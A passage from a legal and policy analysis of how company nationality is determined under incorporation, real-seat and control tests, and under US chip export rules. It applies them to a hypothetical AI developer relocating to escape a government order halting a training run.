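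In *Edil Work 2 Srl, S.T. Srl contro STE Sàrl* (2024), the CJEU held that Italy could not apply its own law across the board to the management decisions of a company established in another member state. The company, whose only asset was a castle near Rome, had converted from an Italian company to a Luxembourg one in 2004 but kept managing the castle. In 2010 its director gave broad powers to an agent who was neither a shareholder nor a board member, and the agent sold the castle. The company sued to cancel the sale, arguing that Italian law did not allow such an appointment. An Italian statute applied Italian law to any company with its administration or main activity in Italy.

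The Court's main reason was that the company might have to obey two sets of company law at once. Italy could still protect creditors, employees and minority shareholders where a decision really threatened them, but a blanket rule gave judges no way to check for such a threat. Italy also could not presume abuse just because a company had its registered office in one country and its business in another. The Italian Supreme Court followed this ruling in May 2025 and applied Luxembourg law to the agent's appointment, according to RDIPP's *The Italian Supreme Court on EU freedom of establishment for companies* (2025).

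EAPIL's *A Conflict-of-Laws Rule for Companies at Last?* (2024) concludes that the judgment ends the real-seat theory for companies from the EEA. In a reply, Gilles Cuniberti pointed out a flaw in the Court's reasoning. Luxembourg itself uses the real-seat test, so its courts would have sent the question back to Italian law, and the company would have faced only one set of rules. His objection is strong on the facts, but it doesn't change what the Court decided.

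### Leaving and arriving

The six judgments look consistent if one separates the state a company is leaving from the state it is entering. It also matters whether the company is moving its managers or its legal form.

| What the company does | What the state it leaves may do | What the state it enters may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its managers and keeps its legal form | Forbid the move, or make the company give up its legal form (Daily Mail, Cartesio) | Very little: it must recognise the company as it is (Centros, Überseering) |
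| Changes its legal form and keeps its managers at home | Protect creditors, staff and minority shareholders, but not demand liquidation (Polbud) or apply its company law to every management decision (Edil Work 2) | Insist on its own conditions, such as a local head office (Polbud) |

This result is awkward for a government trying to enforce a halt order. If the example developer were French, France would have wide power to stop it from moving its executives to Dublin while remaining a French company, a move that would not change its nationality under the incorporation test. France would have much less power to stop it from becoming an Irish company while everyone stayed in Paris, which is the paper move that the real-seat test was meant to defeat.

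France could still apply its safety rules to an Irish company that trains a model in France, because the rulings concern company law and none of them exempts the company from those rules. France would have more difficulty with a training run in Ireland, where it would need its authority over nationals. None of the six cases involved public safety. The Court accepts proportionate restrictions on establishment for overriding reasons of public interest, and blocking the conversion of one developer already under a halt order is far narrower than Italy's rule for every company. Member states must also now check cross-border conversions for abuse. But no court has decided whether a halt order would be enough to justify blocking a conversion.

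### The 1954 treaty between the United States and Germany

German courts usually don't treat a Delaware corporation like the Swiss company in Trabrennbahn, even though it has no right of establishment under EU law. The reason is the Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation that the United States and West Germany signed on 29 October 1954. Under Article XXV(5), each country treats companies formed under the other's law as companies of that other country and recognises their legal status.

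The BGH applied this in January 2003 to the Florida company, which had sold a stake in a German business for 50,000 Deutschmarks and was suing the buyer for the price. The buyer argued that the company could not sue because it was managed only from Germany. The court rejected that defence (Haufe, *Zur Rechts- und Parteifähigkeit einer ausländischen juristischen Person*) because the treaty takes priority over the German real-seat rule. Germany must therefore recognise a company validly formed in the United States wherever its managers are.

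Some German scholars thought that the company should at least have a "genuine link" with the United States, a phrase familiar from *Nottebohm* and *Barcelona Traction*. In the BGH's *Urt. vom 13.10.2004* (2004), about the California software company, the judges left open whether any link was necessary, but held that very little would be enough if it was. The company had an American telephone line that forwarded calls to an answering machine or service, and it had signed a software licence in San Francisco. In a 2007 decision reprinted in IPRspr, a collection of German cross-border cases, a German court gave an even slighter example, a securities account at an American bank.

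As a side effect, the treaty helps the United States as home state by giving a developer that moves to Germany a good reason to remain an American national. If the example developer moves its headquarters to Munich and keeps its Delaware charter, Germany will still treat it as an American company, and its shareholders will keep their limited liability. If it first becomes a Cayman company and then moves to Munich, it loses the treaty's protection and risks becoming a German partnership. Developers moving to Singapore or London don't have this reason to stay American, because courts there recognise foreign companies by their place of incorporation.

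### The American nerve center and British central control

Courts in the United States and Britain use the incorporation test for company law, but they have had to decide where a company is managed for other purposes.

In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court had to decide which state the car-rental company Hertz belonged to. Employees had sued Hertz in a California state court over their pay, and it could move the case to a federal court only if it was not a citizen of California. By statute, a corporation is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. Hertz had its headquarters in New Jersey and about 2,300 of its 11,230 full-time employees in California.

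The Court unanimously chose a "nerve center" test, under which a corporation's principal place of business is where its officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. That will normally be the headquarters, but not if the headquarters is just an office where directors fly in for board meetings. To guard against manipulation, the Court said that if a company's supposed nerve center is only a mail drop, a bare office with a computer or the site of an annual executive retreat, judges should look for the place where the officers actually direct the business.

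The nerve center test is very close to the German real-seat test, since both give more weight to where senior executives do their daily work than to where formal meetings are held. But *Hertz* interprets a statute about access to federal courts, so it does not make a Cayman company run from San Francisco an American national for other purposes. Congress would have to adopt the test in a halt-order statute to give it that effect. US chip export rules already depend partly on where a company is headquartered.

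British tax law puts more weight on the board. De Beers Consolidated Mines was a South African company with its head office and diamond mines at Kimberley. Its directors met both there and in London, where most of them lived, and at the London meetings they made the most important decisions, including those on selling the diamonds. In *De Beers v. Howe* (1906), the House of Lords held that a company resides where its "central management and control actually abides". For De Beers that was London, so it owed British income tax.

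Because of the word "actually", companies have been unable to rely on their own paperwork. In *Unit Construction v. Bullock* (1959), the House of Lords considered subsidiaries in Kenya whose constitutions required their directors to manage them from outside Britain. In practice, the directors let the British parent's board run everything. The Law Lords held that the subsidiaries were resident in Britain, even though the parent had no formal right to manage them. By the same reasoning, if the directors of the example developer's London subsidiary merely sign documents sent from San Francisco, its central management and control is arguably in California.

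### A developer spread over three countries

Suppose the example developer keeps its Delaware charter but reorganises after the halt order. Its board flies to Singapore four times a year, its chief executive and other senior officers work in London, and 1,000 researchers stay in San Francisco.

| Test | Answer | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | United States | The Delaware charter |
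| German real seat | United Kingdom | London executives carry out the main decisions |
| *Hertz* nerve center | United Kingdom | Officers direct and coordinate from London |
| *De Beers* central control | Singapore, or the United Kingdom if the board only approves what London has settled | Where the highest-level decisions really happen |
| Main activity, as in the Italian statute | United States | The research is in San Francisco |

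The researchers don't affect the result of any of the three management tests, although they train the models. The United States can stop them on territorial grounds while they work in San Francisco. Their exclusion from the tests matters if they run the training remotely on servers in a third country and the government wants to order the company itself to shut those servers down.

Small changes in the facts would change the answers. If the board in Singapore studies each large training run and sometimes refuses one, the British tax test points to Singapore, while the German real-seat test still points to London. If the founder stays in San Francisco and the London officers wait for the founder to decide everything important, a judge could find that the real management never left California.

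The hardest company for a court to place would be one whose chief executive works in London, finance chief in Singapore and chief scientist in San Francisco, and who settle everything by video call. The Supreme Court conceded in *Hertz* that such companies would produce hard cases, and told judges to look for the centre of overall direction. That is probably where the person with the final say works. But one person may have the final say on money and another on whether a training run goes ahead, and the management tests apply to the company as a whole. For a halt order, the person who can start or stop the run seems more relevant, but a statute would have to make that explicit.

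### Paper moves and real moves

The real-seat test works well against moves made only on paper. A developer that converts into a Cayman company changes its real seat only if its senior people also live and make decisions somewhere else. If they keep returning to San Francisco to make the decisions, the seat stays there.

Under the real-seat test, a developer may be able to change its nationality by moving only a few people. A developer with several thousand employees might have 20 who make its central decisions. Under a pure version of the test, the company could stop being a US national when those 20 people emigrated, even if it kept its Delaware charter and American shareholders and most of its staff stayed behind. In the strictest version of the doctrine, Frada de Sousa explains, a company that moves its management abroad must be wound up at home and formed again in its new country. That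 makes leaving expensive, but it also ends the home state's claim to the company.

German lawmakers softened that result for their own companies in 2008. They dropped the requirement that a German company have its real seat in Germany, as Peter Kindler explains in a summary in Conflict of Laws' *Latest issue of "Praxis des internationalen Privat- und Verfahrensrechts"* (2009). A German company can now be run from Singapore and remain German, while under Trabrennbahn a Cayman company run from Munich becomes a German partnership. In effect, Germany applies the incorporation test to its own companies and the real-seat test to many foreign ones.

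The uncertainty is more serious for a halt order than for a private lawsuit. Überseering could wait six years for an answer about its status in a dispute over paintwork, but a training run may be over in a few months. A developer also needs to know whether an order binds it before a court can fairly punish it for disobeying. A legislature could help by presuming that a developer's management is still where it was on the date of the order unless the developer proves otherwise.

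The real-seat test is therefore more useful as an addition to the incorporation test than as a replacement for it. If a US statute covered every company that is either formed under American law or managed from the United States, it would still cover the developer after the Cayman conversion, because the managers are in San Francisco, and after the move to Singapore, because the charter is in Delaware. A developer that made both moves would escape both tests, as would the London subsidiary if its own managers really ran it. In both cases the remaining link to the United States would be the Americans who own 62% of the developer.

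## The control test

The control test is based on who owns a company, so it could still cover the example developer after both its charter and its managers had moved abroad. British judges developed the test during the First World War, and governments now use versions of it in sanctions and national security law. The hard parts are deciding what counts as control and tracing it through several layers of companies.

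### The German tyre company

The Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain) was an English company that sold tyres made by its German parent. The parent, based in Hanover, held 23,398 of the English company's 25,000 shares, and German subjects held all but one of the rest. The company secretary, Hans Wolter, who was born in Germany and had become British in 1910, held the remaining share. All the directors were German, and the only one living in England left when war broke out in 1914.

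In October 1914 the company sued the car maker Daimler for about £5,600 for tyres it had supplied before the war. Daimler was willing to pay but feared that paying would be the crime of trading with the enemy. The lower courts ordered Daimler to pay, reasoning that an English company stayed English whoever its shareholders were.

In *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916), the House of Lords threw out the claim because Wolter had no authority to start the lawsuit. The directors who might have given it to him were now enemies. Lord Parker said this made it strictly unnecessary to decide whether an English company could itself be an enemy. He discussed the question anyway because of its importance, and three other judges agreed with him.

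Parker began with the rules for people, whose enemy character in wartime depended on where they lived and whom they helped. A British subject who chose to live in Germany, for example, counted as an enemy. A company's place of incorporation is more like a birthplace than a residence, so Parker needed a corporate equivalent of residence. He chose control, meaning the power to appoint and dismiss a company's officers and to tell them what to do. Otherwise, he argued, a group of Germans could avoid being treated as enemies by registering a company in London. He accepted the *Salomon* rule that a company is a separate person from its shareholders, but thought their character was still relevant to the company's.

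Parker's test was narrower than later summaries suggest. He presumed that an English company doing business through agents in Britain was a friend. It became an enemy if the people who actually controlled it lived in enemy territory or took instructions from enemies. The shareholders' nationality was only evidence of this, and Parker thought that only Parliament could set the percentage of enemy shareholders that would make a company an enemy. He found that the facts about Continental needed close investigation, but did not find that it was an enemy. Lord Halsbury went further. He compared paying Continental to sending gold to the enemy and pleading that the bag was made in England, and he called the company a hostile partnership in substance.

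Lord Shaw and Lord Parmoor agreed that Wolter could not sue, but thought the company was still British. The war had already suspended the rights of its German shareholders and directors, who could not vote, give orders or collect dividends. A government inspector initialled every cheque. In their view, Germans still owned the company but no longer controlled it. Shaw also pointed out that the Crown had told the public, in a proclamation of September 1914, that a company was an enemy only if it was incorporated in an enemy country. He warned that a company whose shares changed hands daily might repeatedly gain and lose enemy status.

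The dissenters were right that Britain had cut the owners off from the company. Parker answered that people who run a company have an interest in satisfying those who can later call them to account, and Wolter's German employers would get their rights back after the war.

Hansard (1916) records that five days after the judgment, an MP told the House of Commons that payments to German companies now counted as trading with the enemy, wherever the companies were registered. He asked for a public list of firms under enemy control. The minister replied that the ruling did not necessarily affect every business under supervision.

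### Retreat and return

Parker described the rule against trading with the enemy as a weapon of wartime self-protection, and peace removed the main reason for asking who controlled a company. There were also commercial reasons to stop asking. *Veil Peeking* (Pargendler 2021) explains that when a company's legal status does not depend on its shareholders, investors can price its shares without knowing who holds the rest, and officials have a clear rule to apply. By the early 1990s the American political economist Robert Reich was predicting that there would be "no national corporations". *Ambivalences of nationality*, a history of the subject by Gehlen, Marx and Reckendrees, opens with his prediction.

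The control test survived in industries that governments wanted to keep under local control. British law once reserved part of cinemas' screen time for films made by "a British subject or a British company". In *Re FG (Films)* (1953), an English court refused that benefit to a company formed in Britain because it was 90% American-owned and had no significant assets or staff. Many countries also capped foreign ownership of broadcasters and airlines.

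Sanctions brought the test back into wide use, because freezing a person's assets achieves little if the person can go on trading through a company, and national security law followed. *Corporate National Identity* (Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak, 2026) discusses the 2024 US statute that declared the video app TikTok to be "controlled by a foreign adversary", meaning China. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and global institutional investors owned about 60% of it. The Supreme Court upheld the statute, mainly because the Chinese authorities might gain access to users' data or manipulate what Americans saw.

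Milhaupt and colleagues see a new test emerging from such cases, based on how much influence a government has over a company. Chinese law, for example, requires citizens and organisations to assist the intelligence services. Parker's test was whose instructions a company's managers were taking. The newer test also covers whose instructions they could be made to take, which makes it much broader and makes control harder to disprove.

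### Ways of measuring control

Counting shares is the simplest method, but shares do not always carry equal votes. Suppose a founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, and outside investors own the other 85, each with one vote. The founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%. ByteDance's Chinese founder similarly kept voting control while outside investors held most of the shares.

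The power to appoint a company's board can be separate from majority ownership of its shares. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26% of the business and the right to appoint its directors. A non-profit has no shareholders, so an official trying to identify who controls the company would have to consider where the foundation was incorporated or who sat on its own board.

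A special share, often called a golden share, gives its holder a veto or other powers out of proportion to any money invested. Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, but only after agreeing to a golden share that gave the US government vetoes over major decisions and a say in board appointments. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the vetoes covered moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh and the company's legal home abroad. A government with such a share in an AI developer could block two of the three moves in advance.

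Governments can also take control away from an owner. Italy used its special powers over strategic companies to strip Sinochem, a Chinese state company, of its governance rights in the tyre maker Pirelli. Sinochem remained the largest shareholder, but according to Milhaupt and colleagues, control effectively passed to an Italian shareholder. A host state could do the same to a developer's American shareholders. That would raise again the argument between Parker and Shaw about whether owners without rights still control a company.

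### Control without shares

Contracts can give control to someone who owns no shares at all. The best-known example is the variable interest entity, or VIE, which Chinese technology companies use because Chinese law bars or limits foreign ownership in much of the internet industry. A typical structure has four parts:

1. The founders form a Cayman company, which sells shares to foreign investors.
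2. The Cayman company owns a subsidiary in China, usually through Hong Kong.
3. A separate Chinese company, the VIE, holds the restricted licences. Its registered shareholders are Chinese citizens, often the founders.
4. The VIE pays the subsidiary most of its profits as service fees. Its shareholders sign over their votes, pledge their shares and give the subsidiary an option to buy them.

The term VIE comes from American accounting rules, which require a company to include in its accounts a business that it directs and whose gains or losses it largely bears, even if it owns none of the shares. Chinese shareholders own all of the VIE, but the Cayman company controls it through contracts.

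Control of this kind depends entirely on the contracts. In 2011 the Chinese internet group Alibaba ended its contractual control of the payments business Alipay, which by then belonged to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Yahoo, a large shareholder in Alibaba, said it had learned of the ownership transfer only afterwards.

The example developer could copy the structure by selling the London subsidiary's shares to British employees for a small sum, keeping the voting rights by power of attorney and collecting the revenue as fees. If a halt-order statute considered only share ownership, the subsidiary would look wholly British. American courts have dealt with similar suspicions. One question in *Bonnar v. United States* (1971) was whether a German cartel was hiding its interests in foreign companies when it placed them with "trusted friends" at the outbreak of war.

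### Ownership chains

Large companies often have other companies as shareholders, so an official has to trace ownership through each company in the chain. Suppose Americans own 60% of company A, and A owns 60% of company B. Multiplying the stakes gives 60% × 60% = 36%, which is the share of B's profits that would reach the Americans if both companies paid everything out. But the Americans can elect A's board, and A can elect B's, so the Americans control B with only a 36% economic stake.

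The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which limits foreign ownership of broadcasters and telephone companies, uses both methods in one rule. Under the FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020), officials multiply the equity stakes at each link. For votes held through corporations, they treat a link as 100% if it is 50% or more or gives actual control. A foreigner with 30% of a company that owns 70% of a broadcaster's parent therefore has 21% of the parent's equity but 30% of its votes.

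The US Treasury's 50 percent rule, which its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) applies to sanctions, does not multiply percentages along a chain of ownership. A "blocked person" is someone whose property the Treasury has frozen. A company is also blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC explains that an indirect stake counts only if it is held through a company that blocked persons themselves own 50% or more of. That company's whole stake then counts and is added to any other stakes that blocked persons hold.

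In the table, X is a blocked person.

| Ownership chain | X's multiplied stake in the last company | Is the last company blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 60% of A, and A owns 60% of B | 36% | Yes |
| X owns 50% of A, A owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C | 12.5% | Yes |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B, and A owns 40% of B | 30% | Yes, because 40% + 10% = 50% |
| X owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B | 49% | No |
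| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, which each own half of C | 25% | No |

If each owner in a chain holds exactly 50% of the next company, the first owner's multiplied stake halves at each link and is about 3% after five links, but the last company is still blocked. A single link of 49% stops the blocked status from passing down the chain. This makes the rule easy to apply but also easy to plan around. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* reports that the Treasury, in new guidance, tells companies to look "beyond legal formalities to underlying practical and economic realities". The law firm concludes that checking for 50% ownership is now the minimum.

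The Treasury designed its rule to extend sanctions to companies owned by sanctioned parties, but a legislature could borrow the method to assign nationality, as the Commerce Department borrowed it for export controls in its 2025 Affiliates Rule. Because ownership of exactly 50% is enough under the rule, a company owned half by Americans and half by Japanese would have both nationalities. To prevent dual nationality, the legislature would have to require more than 50%.

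### The example developer at 62% and at 45%

Under a majority-ownership rule, the example developer and its London subsidiary are both American, because Americans own 62% of the developer. Suppose the developer has 100 million shares and sells about 37.8 million new ones to foreign investors. Americans now own 62 million of the 137.8 million shares, or 45%. Neither company is American under the rule any longer, even though no American has sold a share. A host state's investment fund might readily buy the new shares.

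Losing American nationality does not give the developer a new one. If the foreign 55% belongs to investors from a dozen countries, no other nationality has a majority, and Americans may still be the largest group. Counting votes instead of shares could also reverse the result. If American founders hold 10 million shares that carry ten votes each, then after the share issue Americans have about 152 million of the 227.8 million votes, or 67%.

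Even the original 62% depends on how an investment fund's stake is counted. Suppose 20 percentage points of it belong to a Delaware fund whose investors are 55% foreign. If the fund counts as American because it is incorporated in Delaware, American ownership is 62%. If ownership is traced to the fund's investors, the figure is 42% + (45% × 20%) = 51%. If the fund takes the nationality of its majority investors, the figure is 42%, and the developer was never American under the control test. If the statute requires only that a developer be "majority-owned by US persons", a court has to choose among these results.

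### Listed companies with no main owner

In a large listed company, often no shareholder owns more than a few percent of the shares. The directors propose the candidates for the board and the shareholders usually approve them, so in practice the managers control the company. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described this separation of ownership from control in American business in 1932. For such a company, the control test is close to the real-seat test, because the executives who run it are also the people who most plausibly control it.

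Adding up small shareholders by nationality avoids that result, but it could class TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, as foreign. Foreign investors own about 70% of the company, and six of its ten directors are foreign. Yet TSMC needs the Taiwanese government's permission for overseas joint ventures, and nearly everyone would call it Taiwanese. Its foreign investors don't act together, so their 70% is not a controlling stake in Parker's sense.

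Foreign shareholders are also hard to count, because brokers and funds hold shares for other people. The FCC requires a listed company to count only the foreign shareholders it knows about or should know about, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of petitions for declaratory ruling under section 310(b)* (2024) and the neighbouring rules. Licence holders have also told the FCC that they struggle to prevent changes in the funds that own them. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the FCC gave private companies access to an existing procedure for correcting accidental breaches caused by ownership changes that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. A halt-order statute based on ownership would need similar provisions, or a trade between two pension funds could change a developer's nationality.

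### Whether a supplier of computing power has control

An AI developer may depend on one cloud company for nearly all its computing power. The supplier could stop a training run by switching off the servers, faster than shareholders could by calling a meeting. US foreign-investment rules count a contractual arrangement as control if it gives someone the power to decide a company's important matters.

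An ordinary supply contract does not usually give the supplier control of the developer. The supplier can refuse to serve the developer, but it can't choose the directors or order them to start a training run, and the developer can look for another supplier. Under European Commission merger guidance from 2008, a very important long-term supply agreement can contribute to control when it comes with structural links between the companies, such as a shareholding. A cloud company with 25% of a developer's shares, two board seats and a contractual right to approve large training runs would have a good chance of meeting that standard.

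A home state may not need to show that the developer is its national. If the company supplying the developer's computing power is a national of that state, or the servers are on the state's territory, the state can order the supplier to cut off that power.

### Veil peeking

Critics of the control test often say that it erases the line between a company and its shareholders. Investors accept that line when it protects them from the company's debts, so critics argue that the law should also respect it when it inconveniences the government. The US Supreme Court came close to this view in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Two chemical companies that Israel had owned through other companies claimed the legal privileges of a foreign state's agencies. The Court rejected the claim because the statute required the state itself to own a majority of the shares. The Court also called piercing the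 corporate veil "the rare exception".

Mariana Pargendler, a law professor at Harvard, argues that this confuses veil piercing with what she calls veil peeking. Veil piercing makes shareholders pay a company's debts. Veil peeking gives a company some legal characteristic of its shareholders, such as their nationality, without touching their personal assets. *The Corporation as a Nexus for Regulation* (2020) gives the example of Alice, a French citizen with a few shares in Apple. Nobody would call Apple French because of her. If she controlled Apple, lawmakers and courts would sometimes treat it as French, but she still wouldn't owe its debts.

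*The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness* (Pargendler 2024) traces the mistake to the word "separate". A company is a distinct person with its own rights and duties, but this does not make it separate from its shareholders for every purpose. Human beings are distinct persons too, yet the law makes employers answer for their employees and treats spouses as having shared interests.

Her evidence is that courts have long looked through companies. In 1809, almost ninety years before *Salomon*, the US Supreme Court looked at the citizenship of a bank's shareholders to decide whether the bank could use the federal courts. Under American competition law, a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single actor, so they cannot conspire with each other. In 2015 a Paris court agreed to hear Congolese workers' claims against a Gabonese mining company because a French company had bought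 a majority of its shares. None of these examples depended on fraud. Pargendler concludes that how far to look through a company is a policy choice, to be made separately for each kind of rule.

This convincingly answers the claim that company law rules out a control test. A statute could treat the developer as American because Americans control it, and still not make any of them liable for its fines. But the statute would need careful drafting, because under *Dole* one that refers only to owning shares may not reach past the first company in the chain.

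Pargendler's argument is weaker against a host state, because it shows that governments often look through companies to their owners, not that other governments have to accept the result. The Third Restatement advised against regulating a foreign company merely because Americans own it. The United States would still have authority over the American shareholders. If one American parent held the 62%, Washington could order it to use its votes to stop the training run, but if the stake were spread across thousands of savers and funds, there would be no controlling shareholder to order.

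## How current AI and chip rules decide a company's nationality

Recent US rules on AI and chips usually list several tests of nationality joined by "or", so a company that escapes one can still meet another. For example, a company with a foreign charter can still be covered because of where its headquarters are. The main AI safety laws apply to any developer that sells or builds models in a certain place, largely regardless of nationality.

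### The headquarters clause in US chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a government licence. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A restriction based on destination does not cover a chip sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The bureau addressed that gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. From then on, exporters also needed a licence to supply a company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a country in Group D:5, which contains China and about 20 other countries under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* lists the change among the measures meant to stop companies from getting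 around the controls.

An incorporation test would have worked badly here, because many large Chinese technology groups have a Cayman Islands company at the top. Alibaba's parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so only the headquarters test treats it as Chinese. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so it would apply to a Singapore company set up by Alibaba, even one with its own office and managers.

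At first an exporter broke the rule only if it knew who the chips were for. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, removed that condition for the most powerful chips by moving the clause that covers them into a different regulation (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*). An exporter that honestly mistakes a Chinese-headquartered company for a Singaporean one can therefore be liable.

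In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters asked whether this also ended the headquarters clause. On 31 May 2026 the bureau answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the clause still applied, even to companies located outside China and the other listed countries. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* described this as an extension of the licence requirement, but the bureau says the requirement has existed since 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* points out that exporters have to trace a buyer's parent companies before they ship anything, even to Singapore or the United Arab Emirates.

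### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer could still rent the chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the bureau had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Singapore data centre with no Chinese owner could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a company in Beijing train models on them.

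Since 19 November 2026, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a supplier to have a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere, that provides significant computing power to a company covered by the headquarters clause. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A modern training cluster can have more than a hundred times as many.

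Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two features that make the rule harder to avoid. Data centres networked to work as a unit count together towards the threshold, so an operator can't stay under it by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Also, if a data centre starts serving a Chinese-headquartered customer after its chips have arrived, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

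The rule is less clear when an existing customer changes nationality. Suppose a Singapore developer rents 2,000 chips from a data centre, and a Shanghai company then buys the developer. The data centre is now supplying a company whose ultimate parent is in China, even though it has changed nothing itself. The purpose of the rule suggests that the data centre needs a licence, so to be safe, operators will have to monitor their customers' ownership throughout a contract.

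### What "headquartered" means

The legal effect of these rules depends on where a company is "headquartered," a term the bureau has used for three years with little explanation. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) repeatedly uses "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" without defining either. The May 2026 guidance does not define them, nor do the November 2026 rule's summary and description of the new controls.

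The bureau gives a little guidance in an FAQ about a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S.", where it assumes a company can be both. So having factories or offices in a country does not make a company headquartered there. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company does not become Singaporean by opening a large Singapore office.

A court would probably apply something close to the *Hertz* nerve center test, which may give no clear answer when a company's senior executives work in different countries. An exporter still has to decide where the company's headquarters is, and for the most powerful chips it may be liable if it gets this wrong. Exporters will therefore probably refuse customers whose headquarters location is unclear.

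The term "ultimate parent" is unclear when a company owns only part of a developer. A Chinese company that owns all of a Singapore developer is plainly its parent. If it owns 40% and hundreds of funds hold the rest, it may control the developer in practice, but it is uncertain whether it counts as a parent. The November rule requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. They would therefore have to investigate a 40% stake even if it did not change the developer's classification.

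### Moving to Singapore

Under the headquarters clause, a Chinese developer that moves to Singapore can stop counting as Chinese. Its executives must run it from there, and its ultimate parent company must also be headquartered outside the listed countries.

Until November 2026 that would have let the developer buy advanced chips for a Singapore data centre without a licence. The new rule removed most of the benefit by requiring a licence for all such chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Only buyers with headquarters in the United States, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, are exempt. Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter or other supplier has to report these transactions.

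*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) says the rules create a two-tier system. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can equip their Singapore data centres without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one.

The rule classifies American companies by the same tests, which has odd consequences for the example developer. The table assumes that no other restriction applies.

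| Buyer | Advanced chips for Singapore | Advanced chips for London |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese-founded group now run entirely from Singapore | Licence needed | No licence |
| Example developer with a Cayman charter, still run from San Francisco | No licence, with reporting | No licence |
| Example developer with a Delaware charter, run from Singapore | Licence needed | No licence |
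| Example developer's London subsidiary, with the parent still in San Francisco | No licence, with reporting | No licence |

The developer keeps its privileged position after becoming a Cayman company, because its headquarters has not moved. It loses that position if it moves its headquarters to Singapore, even if it remains a Delaware corporation and therefore an American national under the incorporation test. The rule therefore discourages the second kind of move, apparently by accident.

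The exemption could also undermine a halt order, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters and not on whether the company is in trouble with its own government. While the example developer is still in San Francisco, it could have its London subsidiary fill a Singapore data centre with chips for the forbidden run, and the supplier would only need to report the shipment. To prevent this, the United States would have to withhold the exemption from companies under a halt order. The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced licensing category for the weights of advanced models, so the developer would not need a licence under that category to send the half-trained model to the same data centre.

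Washington also has some influence over host states. The bureau has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tougher chip controls. According to Garekar, Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and did not condone companies using their Singapore connections to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. That statement was about Chinese access to chips, and Singapore might be less willing to cooperate with Washington over a well-funded American developer that wanted to bring it jobs and investment.

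### The Affiliates Rule

The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them with many or all American goods. Before September 2025, the list did not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiary if it was a separate legal person, so the company could set up a new subsidiary and try to buy through it.

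The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The Federal Register notice of November 2025 confirms that officials add the listed companies' stakes together. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and trade risks, notes that the rule also traces ownership through chains of companies, as the US Treasury's 50 percent rule does.

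The rule is based on ownership, not control, so a listed company that appoints most of a board but holds only 40% of the shares does not trigger it. Listing a company can restrict its subsidiaries but not its parent. An exporter that knows a listed company has a stake but can't establish how large the stake is must get a licence before going ahead.

The Affiliates Rule covers a case that the headquarters clause could miss. Suppose two listed Chinese companies each own 25% of a developer headquartered in London, and scattered British investors own the rest. Neither Chinese company is clearly the developer's ultimate parent, but their combined stake is 50%, so the Affiliates Rule would apply.

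The rule is not in force because the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Days before the year ended, the bureau issued *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Kharon links the extra two months to efforts to reach a wider trade deal. A home state could likewise bargain away a halt order if the host state had something it wanted.

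The bureau can put only foreign persons on the Entity List, so it can't list a developer that is still American. If the developer moved abroad and became a foreign company, the bureau could list it and cut off its supply of American chips. If the Affiliates Rule were in force, the developer's foreign subsidiaries would lose their supply too.

### The definition in the TikTok statute

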